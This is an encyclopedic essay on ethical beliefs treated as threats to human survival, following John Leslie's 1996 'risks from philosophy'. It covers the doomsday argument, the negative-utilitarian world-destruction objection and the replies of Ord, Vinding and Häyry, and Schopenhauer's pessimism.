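# Ethical and Philosophical Beliefs as Threats to Human Survival

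## John Leslie's 1996 list of dangers from philosophy

Risks from philosophy are beliefs and patterns of reasoning that could help bring about human extinction. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie introduced the heading in 1996, in a survey of the ways humanity might die out. Most of that survey concerns physical dangers such as nuclear war, new diseases and asteroid impacts. Unlike these, a belief can lead to extinction only through what people do, such as launching weapons, declining to pay for precautions, having no children, or handing the world over to something else. Philosophers argued over some of these beliefs long before anyone could end the species, and most of those who defend them today do not want anyone killed.

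### The book and its three groups of dangers

Leslie taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Ontario and wrote mainly on cosmology, religion and ethics. In *The End of the World* (1996) he sorted the dangers to humanity into three groups. Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford electrical engineer, went through the dangers one by one in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education.

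Leslie first lists seven risks that people already recognised: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. He then lists risks that people often overlook. Seven of these are natural, including volcanic eruptions, comets and asteroids, and nearby exploding stars. Nine are manmade, ranging from genetic engineering and nanotechnology to the creation of a new big bang in a laboratory. Both the natural and manmade lists end with "something-we-know-not-what". His last group is "risks from philosophy".

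Leslie lists "unwillingness to rear children" among the manmade disasters, separately from the philosophical dangers, although beliefs may well contribute to it. John Reilly, a lawyer, reports in his review of the book in *The Long View* (1998) that Leslie calculated humanity would be extinct by the year 2400 if everyone had Germany's birth rate. The date looks too early. German women at the time had about 1.3 children each, so each generation would be about 62 per cent the size of the one before, and thirteen generations of thirty years would shrink the 5.7 billion people of 1996 to about eleven million. Still, a birth rate permanently below replacement would eventually end the species. Bracewell thought the risk to publicize was the opposite one, that people might fail to build institutions that could curb population growth.

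Leslie's estimate of the total danger relied on the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised. Roughly one in ten humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, a person living today has a fairly ordinary place in its history. If humanity goes on to settle the galaxy, that person belongs to an early fraction of all humans, perhaps one in ten thousand or far fewer. Leslie held that we should be reluctant to think our position so exceptional and therefore raise our estimate of the chance of early extinction.

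The step relies on Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and Reilly illustrates it with a lottery. Suppose you think it 98 per cent likely that a lottery has 1,000 tickets and 2 per cent likely that it has only ten. Your ticket then comes out among the first three. That had a chance of 0.3 in the small lottery and 0.003 in the large one, so the probability of the small lottery rises to

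(0.02 × 0.3) ÷ (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.003) ≈ 0.67.

Reasoning of this kind led Leslie to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5 per cent to 40 per cent, as he recounted in *The end is nigh* (1996). In the book he was a little more hopeful and put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Doom soon?* (1997), sympathised with the main thrust of the book but found the doomsday argument unconvincing. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no special reason to fear philosophy, because it raises the probability of every cause of early extinction in the same proportion.

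### The entries under philosophy

Bracewell names four of Leslie's philosophical risks as examples: "threats associated with religions; Schopenhauerian pessimism; negative utilitarianism; and the prisoner's dilemma." Leslie's book also lists ethical relativism and similar doctrines, and the refusal to give moral weight to people who will exist only if we act in certain ways.

Four of these entries are doctrines about value. Schopenhauerian pessimists think that non-existence is better than life; Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, called the world "hell". Negative utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the least suffering, and they give happiness less weight or none. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture, a group or a person, which would make the badness of extinction relative too. Leslie believed in objective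 value, and Reilly singles out his argument against David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who traced morality to human feeling. The fourth doctrine is that merely possible people, those who will never live unless we do something to bring them about, have no moral weight. On this view, the billions who would never be born after an extinction don't count morally.

Religion is a less precise entry on Leslie's list because it covers many beliefs with opposite effects. Believers who expect God to end the world on a fixed day, or to protect it whatever people do, may see little point in preventing a catastrophe. Others may think that humans have a duty to look after creation. Bracewell complained that Leslie left out the Bible's visions of destruction, in Genesis and Isaiah, despite their influence on how people behave.

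In the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about rational choice, each of two parties does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, each ends up worse off than if both had cooperated. Two nuclear powers that reason this way may keep arming, or strike first, even though each would prefer peace. Leslie devoted a chapter to this puzzle and to nuclear revenge, the question of whether a country should retaliate once its weapons have failed to deter an attack.

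Philosophical risks therefore differ in kind from the rest of the list. A nuclear war that grew out of prisoner's-dilemma reasoning would also be an instance of nuclear war, the first entry among the recognised risks. A population that dwindled because people had come to think birth a harm would fall under unwillingness to rear children. Bracewell criticised Leslie for offering only what he felt "inclined to say" about the total risk, when actuaries have standard methods for combining several risks of death. Those methods suit separate causes, such as an asteroid and a plague, but adding a figure for negative utilitarianism to one for biological warfare would count some of the same deaths twice. It would be more sensible to estimate how much a given belief raises the chance of some physical disaster, or lowers the chance that people prevent it.

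Leslie also criticized his profession beyond the entries on the list. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) quotes his complaint that professional philosophers by the score "recognize no moral call" to preserve humanity. By Reilly's account, Leslie argued that the leading ethical theories of the day gave leaders no rational ground for deciding to preserve humanity, and he criticized John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* in particular. Rawls, the most influential political philosopher of the period, treated justice as fairness. Leslie objected that fairness governs how we treat existing people but creates no particular duty to make them better off overall, and does not imply that a large population is better than a small one, or even better than none.

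That complaint is about what Rawls's theory leaves out. Someone can accept his account of fairness and want humanity to survive for other reasons, because a theory of just institutions need not include every reason for acting. Reilly also mentions ethicists with a much bolder view, that it would be better to have no human population at all because any population will include some unhappy people. Leslie saw danger in both, but they differ greatly. A head of government who found no duty to preserve humanity in Rawls could still want to preserve it out of ordinary concern for living people and their children. If the same leader took the bolder view seriously, it would count against acting on that concern.

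Reilly thought the book was "a bit of a mess" and its treatment of the ethics of survival by far the best part. He also explained why it might matter in practice if an ethical theory gives no guidance on survival. Survival may require leaders to make a deliberate decision, such as whether to answer a nuclear first strike or whether to bear heavy costs now to limit warming that will mostly harm people born later. If Leslie is right, leaders who look to ethics for guidance on such decisions would find very little.

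### How Leslie put the case to newspaper readers

In February 1996, a month before the book came out, Leslie set out his case in Times Higher Education, then a weekly newspaper for universities. He turned to philosophy late in the article, after nuclear weapons, germ warfare, damage to the ozone layer, runaway warming, and physics experiments that might in theory destroy the planet or the galaxy. He first raised it when discussing computers. Some researchers thought it might be good for machines to replace everyone, and Leslie suspected "bad philosophy" in this view because it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious.

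Leslie then turned to ethics, where he wrote that bad philosophy was "definitely present" in theories on which the end of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. He picked out the idea that ethics is only a means of reducing conflict between people, if any people exist, and the idea that merely possible people, who would never live if we lost the ozone layer, cannot have anything as real as a right to be born. He concluded that such doctrines added "yet another threat to our survival", at least "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers."

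The last clause is partly a joke, but much of the argument depends on it. Leslie offers some evidence, though thin, for the other dangers in the article: the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer countries, the pollution left by the Soviet bomb programme, and the virus that killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it reached Australia. He gives no example of a person or government that acted on one of the ethical doctrines. His closest example is an unnamed computer expert who had announced that he was working towards the replacement of humans. Leslie's arguments against the doctrines, good or bad, cannot settle whether anyone listens to philosophers, because that depends on how ideas spread and what people do with them.

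Leslie had already argued with philosophers who were indifferent to extinction in a 1983 article. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, ended a long list of threats with "even the arguments of the many philosophers who see no duty" to keep humanity in existence, though he still thought that humans might well have a good chance of lasting another five centuries. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, urged readers to do all they could to improve humanity's chance of settling the galaxy, and to resist philosophers who thought the end of humanity "would be no tragedy". He no longer expressed his earlier reservation about whether anyone listens to such philosophers.

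The two later formulations also have different targets. A philosopher may see no duty to keep humanity going and still think its end would be a tragedy, just as someone may grieve over the end of a friendship that nobody was obliged to continue.

### Going extinct and being extinct

To judge whether extinction would be a tragedy, one has to distinguish going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state of there being no more humans. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread dying painfully but feel nothing about no longer existing, or may dread both.

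Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. They disagree about whether anything else matters, and the philosopher Émile Torres sorts their views into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out causes harm. On further-loss views, the absence of humans is also bad, because of what will then never happen. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

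If a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week, the situation gets worse with each death until the last person dies, according to all three families of views, at least in their usual forms. At that point, holders of an equivalence view see no further change. Holders of a further-loss view see a sudden, possibly enormous worsening. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who made this idea famous, held that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 per cent. Pro-extinctionists see an improvement once nobody is left, although most of them condemn the killing that led to it.

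The families come apart most clearly where nobody is harmed along the way.

| View | A violent catastrophe kills everyone | Everyone freely chooses to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the early deaths | Not bad, if the choice harms nobody |
| Further-loss | Very bad for the same reasons, and worse again because the future is gone | Bad, even if nobody suffers |
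| Pro-extinctionist | A very bad process, followed by a state better than continuing | Better than continuing |

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick noticed the oddity in the last column early. He found nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. How much a further-loss view adds depends on what its holder expects the future to contain. Some writers who count digital people in computer simulations estimate 10<sup>58</sup> or more possible future lives. Others care that extinction would leave work unfinished, such as a complete science of the universe, or would remove what may be the only beings who can tell right from wrong.

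These views are about what is good or bad, and they do not settle what anyone may do. Knutsson, who thinks the expected value of the future is negative, rules out violence. He regards two proposals as peaceful and defensible: that humans should stop having children, and that humanity should spend nothing on trying to secure its survival. A critic who shares Leslie's fears can accept that Knutsson sincerely rejects violence and still worry, because either proposal could lead to extinction if enough people adopted it.

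A belief could lead to human extinction in four ways. Someone who thinks extinction desirable could try to cause it. People who see little wrong with extinction could fail to spend money or effort on stopping a disaster they did not cause. A population persuaded that birth is a harm, or not worth the trouble, could stop having children and die out one generation at a time. People could also willingly hand the future to something they consider better than themselves, such as machines, and consent to disappear.

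The routes differ in how many people they require. A single group with the right weapon might manage deliberate destruction, while extinction through childlessness would require almost everyone in the world to stop having children for as long as it took. Neglect requires only the people who control the relevant budgets, but a disaster must also occur.

Traditional utilitarianism, the usual point of comparison for other ethical theories, holds that an act is right exactly when no other available act would produce a greater sum of happiness minus suffering (Knutsson 2017). Happiness and suffering have equal weight. Future people normally count the same as present ones, so a traditional utilitarian has a strong reason to keep humanity going if future lives would be happy on the whole. If the future held more suffering than happiness, the same sum would count in favour of ending humanity.

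### False, repugnant or dangerous

Critics of these beliefs often charge, sometimes all at once, that a belief is false, that it has a repugnant implication, or that it is dangerous. A belief has a repugnant implication if it implies that something appalling would be acceptable in some real or imagined case. It is dangerous if disaster becomes more likely when people hold it.

To show that negative utilitarianism is false, a critic has to show that happiness matters in its own right. To show that it has a repugnant implication, critics usually imagine someone who can kill everyone painlessly and point out that, on this theory, doing so would be right. They generally offer the case as evidence that the theory is false, since killing everyone would be wrong and a theory that implies otherwise is probably mistaken. But the case shows nothing about what negative utilitarians are likely to do.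 To judge that, one would need to know how many there are, what means they have, and what else they believe about violence and cooperation. Knutsson observes that phrases about destroying the world by force "paint a picture of the negative utilitarian as a dangerous fanatic", but the thought experiment cannot establish that negative utilitarians are dangerous.

A belief may also be dangerous without having shocking consequences in any thought experiment, because it makes people slack about prevention. Even a true belief may be dangerous. But calling a belief dangerous because it makes extinction likelier assumes that extinction is bad, and pessimists deny that being extinct is bad. A critic of pessimism must therefore either argue that it is false or object only to the harm people would suffer while going extinct, which most pessimists also want to avoid.

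Leslie charges some philosophical views with being false, repugnant and dangerous, sometimes all within a few lines. In the newspaper article, he uses "bad philosophy" to mean false philosophy, and he gives a reason in the case of computers, whose consciousness he doubts. He finds repugnant the theories on which the end of all intelligent life would be no tragedy. He makes the charge of danger, which he supports least, with the phrase "yet another threat to our survival".

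His critics mostly appealed to repugnance in their replies. Tännsjö objected that Leslie had neglected Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which follows from the principle that one outcome is better than another whenever it contains more total well-being. Under that principle, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The same principle is also among the strongest grounds for keeping humanity going, so anyone who relies on it has a repugnant implication of their own to explain.

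In a 1997 reply, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright wrote that he could not join Leslie in finding it "scandalous" that some philosophers feel unable to say it is good that humanity survives (Knutsson's translation from the Swedish). Declining to call humanity's survival good is a weaker position than wanting humanity to end, and someone who holds it might still do as much as anyone else to keep humanity alive.

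## Negative utilitarianism and the argument about destroying the world

Negative utilitarianism grew out of a note in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in which Karl Popper (1945) suggested replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". Popper wrote the book to defend democracy, and he thought that a government that set out to maximize happiness was apt to become a benevolent dictatorship. He also denied that suffering and happiness are symmetrical, because a person in pain has an urgent claim on our help, while someone who is already doing well has no comparable claim to more happiness.

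Popper called his formula one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". In the same note he listed tolerance towards all who are not themselves intolerant, and the fight against tyranny. Later philosophers treated the principle about suffering as a complete theory of right and wrong. Leslie's worry and nearly all the debate since concern that theory.

### The ruler with a painless weapon

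In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart, better known as Ninian Smart, the scholar of religion, gave the theory its name and its best-known objection. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so a negative utilitarian must regard using it as the ruler's duty. Smart thought that we would "assuredly regard such an action as wicked". The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already published the argument in 1955, as Simon Knutsson recounts in *The world destruction argument* (2019). Hedenius raised it against his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils.

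In premises, the argument runs:

1. An act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less suffering.
2. Someone can kill everyone instantly and painlessly.
3. If people go on living there will be some suffering, and if everyone dies now there will be none.
4. So killing everyone is right. Since every alternative leaves more suffering, it is also a duty.
5. But killing everyone would be wrong.
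6. So the first premise is false.

Smart's own version has a gap at the third step because his weapon kills only humans. Negative utilitarians also count animal suffering, so the ruler would reduce total suffering only if animals did not suffer more in a world without people. Knutsson closes the gap by allowing the weapon to kill every sentient being on Earth.

Few people will reject the fifth step, but they may accept it for different reasons. Smart suggested that a utilitarian could explain the wickedness by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed. Someone else might say that the victims had a right to live, or that nobody may kill billions of people who have not agreed to die. If the act is wrong because of the lost happiness, a killer who creates even more happiness elsewhere has made up for it. If the killing itself is wrong, creating happiness elsewhere cannot make up for it,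 and the objection counts against any theory that judges acts by their results alone.

Ninian Smart admitted that the example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, whose other two principles would presumably condemn the ruler as a tyrant. He replied that we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the weapon goes off. This reply works only if tyranny is bad solely because of its effects on suffering. Popper did describe the fight against tyranny as a way to safeguard his other principles, but one of those was tolerance, which includes respect for other people's moral decisions, and a ruler who kills everyone does not respect those decisions. J. J. C. Smart, the utilitarian philosopher and Ninian's brother, wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that it would be uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian in Ninian's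 sense.

### Strong, lexical and weak forms

How far the objection applies depends on how much weight a negative utilitarian gives to happiness. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes four positions in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He wrote the essay for friends in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, after discovering that some of them were negative utilitarians.

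In the absolute form, which most writers call strong, only suffering counts. In the lexical form, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering, so in practice it only breaks ties. (The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.) In the lexical threshold form, happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but beyond some amount of suffering, no amount of happiness is enough. In the weak form, suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering.

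The painless weapon is a problem for the strong and lexical forms in any world that would otherwise contain suffering. For the threshold form, it matters how bad the suffering would be. Someone who holds this form could let a mostly happy world with a few headaches continue, but the real future will almost certainly contain torture and agonising illness, the usual examples of suffering that no happiness can outweigh. A weak negative utilitarian would use the weapon only if future suffering, multiplied by its extra weight, exceeded future happiness.

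All four positions assume that the right act is the one with the best outcome. A person can reject that assumption and still think suffering matters more than happiness. Someone who believes that relieving pain is our most urgent duty, but also that people have a right not to be killed, has no reason to use the weapon. The objection therefore applies only to views that both give suffering very heavy weight and judge killing only by its results.

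### The same objection against traditional utilitarianism

Most philosophers who have used the argument prefer another theory that also judges acts by their results, usually traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson thinks this preference needs a better defence, because traditional utilitarianism also implies that killing everyone would sometimes be right. He collects five "elimination arguments" from earlier writers.

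Two of the arguments target negative utilitarianism. The first, Elimination, is the argument of Hedenius and Smart. In the second, Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise except for some suffering, which may be mild and brief. If someone could painlessly kill all its inhabitants, the negative utilitarian would have to approve of the killing.

The other three concern traditional utilitarianism. In Traditional Utilitarian Elimination, the future would contain more suffering than happiness, so killing everyone painlessly would raise the total to zero. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater, though the gain may be tiny. Suboptimal Paradise is the same, except that the people killed live in a paradise without suffering. The American philosopher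 Dale Jamieson had already written in 1984 that many philosophers rejected traditional utilitarianism partly because it seemed to permit killing people painlessly and replacing them, but according to Knutsson, the point has hardly come up in the academic literature since.

Some invented figures show how the two theories diverge.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
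| Humanity continues | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Someone ends everything painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone kills and replaces everyone | 1,300 | 300 | 1,000 |

A strong negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering and ranks ending first, continuing second and replacing last. A traditional utilitarian looks at the final column and reverses that order. Both therefore rank a massacre first, and each considers the other's massacre the worst outcome. The traditional utilitarian would want humanity to continue if nobody could create the replacements. The negative utilitarian would want the same if nobody could end everything, and would then defend humanity against anyone who proposed to replace it.

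On the weak form, suppose each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of happiness. Continuing is then worth 1,000 − 100*w*, replacing is worth 1,300 − 300*w*, and ending is still worth nothing. Replacing is best if *w* is below 1.5, ending is best if *w* is above 10, and continuing is best in between. With a weight of 2, continuing scores 800 and replacing 700. On these figures, a moderate negative utilitarian is the only one of the three who would leave everybody alive. Other figures would give other limits, and no weight rules out killing in every case, but giving suffering some extra weight does not automatically make a utilitarian more willing to kill.

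Defenders of the traditional theory can reply that it recommends killing everyone less often. Knutsson answers that "less often" means little until someone explains how to count possible situations, and that in cases like the one above only the traditional utilitarian would kill and replace. This answer seems too quick, because a strong negative utilitarian has a reason to use a painless weapon in any world with some suffering, which includes every world we are likely to live in. The traditional utilitarian has such a reason only if the future is bleak or better beings could replace us.

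A future with negative total well-being may be more plausible than it sounds. J. J. C. Smart thought that a traditional utilitarian could want to blow up the world only if they shared Schopenhauer's pessimism. Knutsson points out that the theory requires only that the future total be negative, even if most beings alive now are happy, and that the total includes animals. He reports how F. Bailey Norwood, an agricultural economist, and Sara Shields, a specialist in animal welfare, rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave beef cattle 6, and Shields gave them 2. For caged laying hens, their ratings were −8 and −7. Norwood and Shields disagreed sharply about chickens raised for meat, which they rated 3 and −8. As Knutsson says, these ratings are judgment calls, but chickens far outnumber cattle, and a traditional utilitarian who trusted the lower figures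 could not assume that the present total is positive.

Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something worse, which negative utilitarians would approve, is less objectionable than killing someone to make room for a happier person. People already accept the first in some cases, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, but they do not accept the second. The objection to the second is persuasive, but the defence of the first is weaker. The injured animal has only pain ahead of it and the would-be murderer threatens others, while most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are neither in agony nor dangerous, and want to go on living.

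Knutsson would not accept that they lose anything good, because he holds that no experience is ever better than neutral. When he examines his own best moments, including major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief. If that is true of everyone, the happiness column in the table should contain only zeros, and traditional and negative utilitarians would agree about what to do. Knutsson concedes that this may be a basic disagreement about which he has little more to say. Readers who think some of their experiences have been better than neutral will find the weapon harder to excuse than he does.

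Knutsson's main conclusion does not depend on this. Someone who abandons negative utilitarianism because it would permit killing everyone cannot solve the problem by becoming a traditional utilitarian. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism, and has looked for new objections that do not. But Knutsson's comparison does not help the negative utilitarian answer someone who thinks that killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences, because that person can reject both theories for the same reason.

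### Whether killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice

Negative utilitarians often reply that nobody will ever be in the ruler's position. This is relevant to how dangerous the theory is, but it does not answer the objection, because the thought experiment assumes a weapon that works.

One difficulty is that the attempt would probably fail. In 2019 Knutsson judged that a nuclear war would seemingly leave survivors and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. Failure would be terrible by the negative utilitarian's own standard, since it would leave injured, bereaved and starving people behind. Suppose, in the example above, that a failed attempt raised future suffering from 100 to 200. If the attempt had a one in five chance of success, the expected suffering would be 0.8 × 200 = 160, compared with 100 if no attempt were made. The attempt would reduce expected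 suffering only if its chance of complete success were better than even. In a note in *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), Matti Häyry likewise says that a utilitarian who knew the odds would not try.

This reply depends on the odds, however, and technology may change them. Knutsson considers artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human ability across a wide range of tasks), which he regards as one of the more feasible causes of extinction. A negative utilitarian has a special reason to avoid this method, because an AI that killed everyone might then spread through space in search of resources and create vastly more beings who can suffer. Destroying humanity this way would resemble the third row of the table more than the second.

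Another reason for restraint is the need for cooperation. People with unusual values can seldom get what they want without help, and a movement known to favour killing everyone would have few allies against factory farming or untreated pain. Knutsson adds a more speculative argument based on non-causal decision theory, in which a person's choice counts as evidence about what similar people choose elsewhere. If the universe is large enough to contain many such agents, someone who decides to kill everyone against their wishes should expect more of the others to do things that she would hate. This argument will not persuade anyone who rejects that kind of decision theory. The ordinary case for cooperation is stronger, but it assumes a long campaign in which other people can retaliate or withdraw their help, so it gives no reason for restraint to someone who is certain of killing everyone tomorrow.

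Human survivors might also help reduce suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals could live and starve on the vacated land, with nobody left who might learn to relieve their suffering. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Humans might one day reduce suffering on other planets, or settle space more kindly than some other species would. But Knutsson also lists considerations on the other side, including that humanity could spread suffering through space on an enormous scale, which extinction would prevent.

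Nobody knows how these possibilities balance out. Knutsson does not claim to settle the matter, but he thinks killing everyone is about as likely to someday be the best option for a negative utilitarian as killing and replacing everyone is for a traditional one. The argument about survivors does establish that a negative utilitarian's support for human survival depends on a forecast, and that support could disappear if she came to expect space settlement to multiply suffering.

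Some utilitarians reply that a good person should not calculate in such cases, because she will usually do more good by acquiring firm habits and rules, including a rule against killing. Knutsson does not think this rescues either theory, because the massacre would still be right whenever it had the best results, and it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be ready to carry it out. He is right about the theory, but a society of utilitarians would be much safer if they could not bring themselves to kill than if they kept the question open.

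### Ord's criticism and Vinding's reply

Ord's argument goes beyond the example of the ruler and the weapon. He asks the strong negative utilitarian to imagine a joyful utopia without suffering that is about to lose almost all its joy. The inhabitants will be left with muzak and potatoes, but will not suffer. A strong negative utilitarian is indifferent between the utopia and the world that would replace it. Against the lexical form, Ord imagines that one of the inhabitants will prick a thumb on a rose thorn. He points out that it would be obligatory to take away everybody's joy if this were the only way to prevent the prick.

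Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of suffering, answered Ord in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*. He thinks Ord gets his result by starting in the utopia, which makes the other world look like a loss. Suppose instead that no world exists yet, and that we can create either blissful people or people who are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. Vinding does not find it obvious that choosing the untroubled world would be a mistake. He has a point about the framing, which gives Ord's argument some of its force. Even from an empty start, though, many people would choose the blissful world, and a strong negative utilitarian has to say that they have no reason to.

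Ord's argument against the threshold form uses a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely many times as bad as the next, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. A defender of the threshold form agrees that some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness should also outweigh the agony, which the defender denies. To avoid this conclusion, the defender must accept a sudden jump in badness somewhere in the series, perhaps between two pains that the sufferer can hardly tell apart. Vinding replies that the argument assumes that numbers can represent the badness of pains and that we can add those numbers up. Someone who holds that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks has already rejected that way of adding. This answers the arithmetical argument, but the defender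 must still explain where along the series trade-offs stop being acceptable, or why the boundary can be blurred.

The argument Ord considers his main one applies to every form of negative utilitarianism. People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they go to the gym or run for a bus to reach the theatre. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, with both measured by how much they affect a person's well-being. If suffering counts three times as much morally, the exchange scores 10 − 15 = −5, and a weak negative utilitarian must oppose something that is good for everyone. Vinding doubts that people in such cases are really trading suffering for happiness, since exercise prevents illness and the theatre relieves boredom. He also suggests that suffering may lower a person's well-being more than equally intense happiness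 raises it. If so, the 5 units already include the extra weight, and the exchange really is good. But this second reply makes the weak form very similar to traditional utilitarianism with a gloomier account of well-being.

Ord's argument about hospitals is the part of his essay most directly relevant to danger. He argues that if most lives contain more bad than good, saving them is generally harmful, and a negative utilitarian should admire the health system that saves the fewest people. He suggests North Korea's. Vinding answers that someone who wanted to minimise suffering would more plausibly copy Belgium or the Netherlands, where patients can obtain strong pain relief and voluntary euthanasia is legal. Vinding must be right about North Korea, where a failing health system leaves people to die in pain. He adds that a living person may prevent a great deal of suffering in others, and that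 some versions of the theory count a frustrated wish to live as bad in itself. Still, someone who counts only felt suffering would value saving a patient's life for its effects on other people, or because the death would be painful, and would give no weight to the years of happiness the patient gains.

### Häyry's second need

Häyry, a Finnish philosopher, tries to keep the priority of suffering while removing the duty to kill. He replaces the single aim of minimising suffering with two basic needs: to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, which he calls autonomy. He regards the frustration of either need as equally bad, and still gives happiness no weight. If an act would reduce the frustration of some people's needs by increasing that of others, his theory does not settle the case, and he leaves it to a wider ethical inquiry.

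Häyry tests the theory on a Big Red Button that would make humanity disappear at once. He asks whether something frustrates a basic need, whether the one affected accepts it, and, if not, whether they can remedy it themselves or need help from others. He thinks continued existence frustrates people's needs, and increasingly so over time. But humanity can choose to accept this, and if it does, nobody has a duty to end its existence. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives, but not the lives of those who want to go on. If everyone freely agreed to die out, he thinks that would be rational, but still not a moral duty. He extends some of this protection to animals because their instincts usually lead them to avoid death, and he would rather treat that as a will to survive than risk overriding one.

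In Häyry's account, autonomy is presented as the main reason not to press the button, but the clause about conflicts matters more. If he had simply added frustrated autonomy to suffering and told us to minimise the total, a strict minimiser might well press it. Doing so would override the wishes of everyone alive once, but it would prevent all future suffering and frustrated autonomy, including that of every generation that would otherwise have lived. Häyry avoids this conclusion because the clause forbids trading one person's needs against another's, and he acknowledges that it takes him outside standard utilitarianism.

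Häyry's treatment of humanity as one agent that can accept its own suffering is also open to question. People born a century from now have accepted nothing. When Häyry discusses having children, he counts the frustration awaiting them as a serious objection, so future people would have to count here too. The button would then present a conflict between people alive now and people yet to come, and his theory should defer the decision to the wider inquiry. That would still be a great improvement on Smart's ruler, who has a duty to fire, but the reason not to press the button would have to come from outside the theory.

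### The danger that remains

Very few people hold the view Smart attacked. Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding disputes this, quoting a list by Knutsson that includes the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and John Watkins, who called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian". The list is short, and several people on it hold only a similar view. One small group might be enough to destroy the world, but it would have to reject any rule against killing, trust its forecast that an empty Earth means less suffering in the universe, and be confident of leaving no survivors. Smart stipulates a ruler who meets all these conditions. In practice, a careful negative utilitarian would doubt at least the last two, so the greater worry is a careless one, or someone who already wanted to destroy things and found the theory convenient.

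A traditional utilitarian who believed just as firmly in better replacements would be about as worrying. Someone who thinks Leslie was right to list negative utilitarianism among the dangers to survival should be prepared to list traditional utilitarianism too, even though it is more respectable.

Negative utilitarians are more likely to endanger humanity by neglecting its survival than by attacking it, although this neglect would affect fewer measures than it first appears. A strong negative utilitarian has no reason to fund humanity's survival merely because future people would be happy. But she has excellent reasons to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics, since nearly all of them would leave large numbers of people alive and in misery. She would therefore agree with everyone else about most of the spending. She might disagree about measures that matter only in the most extreme catastrophes,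 such as a stocked refuge intended to keep a few thousand people alive after everyone else has died.

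## Pessimism about life and the case against having children

Philosophical pessimists hold that life is not worth living, or that non-existence is better than existence. Unlike negative utilitarians, most of them have no theory that makes preventing suffering a duty. The German philosophers who made pessimism a school in the nineteenth century expected that if humanity ended, it would be by its own choice. Antinatalists think that bringing new people into existence is wrong or always a harm, but they ask only that people have no children. If everyone stopped having children today, the last human would die in about 120 years.

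### Schopenhauer on willing and suffering

Schopenhauer published his best-known argument in 1818, in the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation*. He believed that the inner nature of everything, including people, is will, a striving with no final goal. In *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, Simmons divides the argument into two steps.

First, Schopenhauer argued that to strive is to suffer. A hungry woman feels a lack and suffers until she eats. Eating ends her hunger but not her striving, which has no final goal. Soon she wants something else, or she finds nothing definite to want and becomes bored, which Schopenhauer considered as great a torment as need. He wrote that life swings "back and forth like a pendulum between pain and boredom".

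This shows only that happiness cannot last, and there might still be good moments in between. Schopenhauer's second step was to deny that there are any, arguing that every pleasure satisfies some desire and so is only a release from the pain of wanting. Knutsson made a similar claim after he examined his own best moments and found mainly relief.

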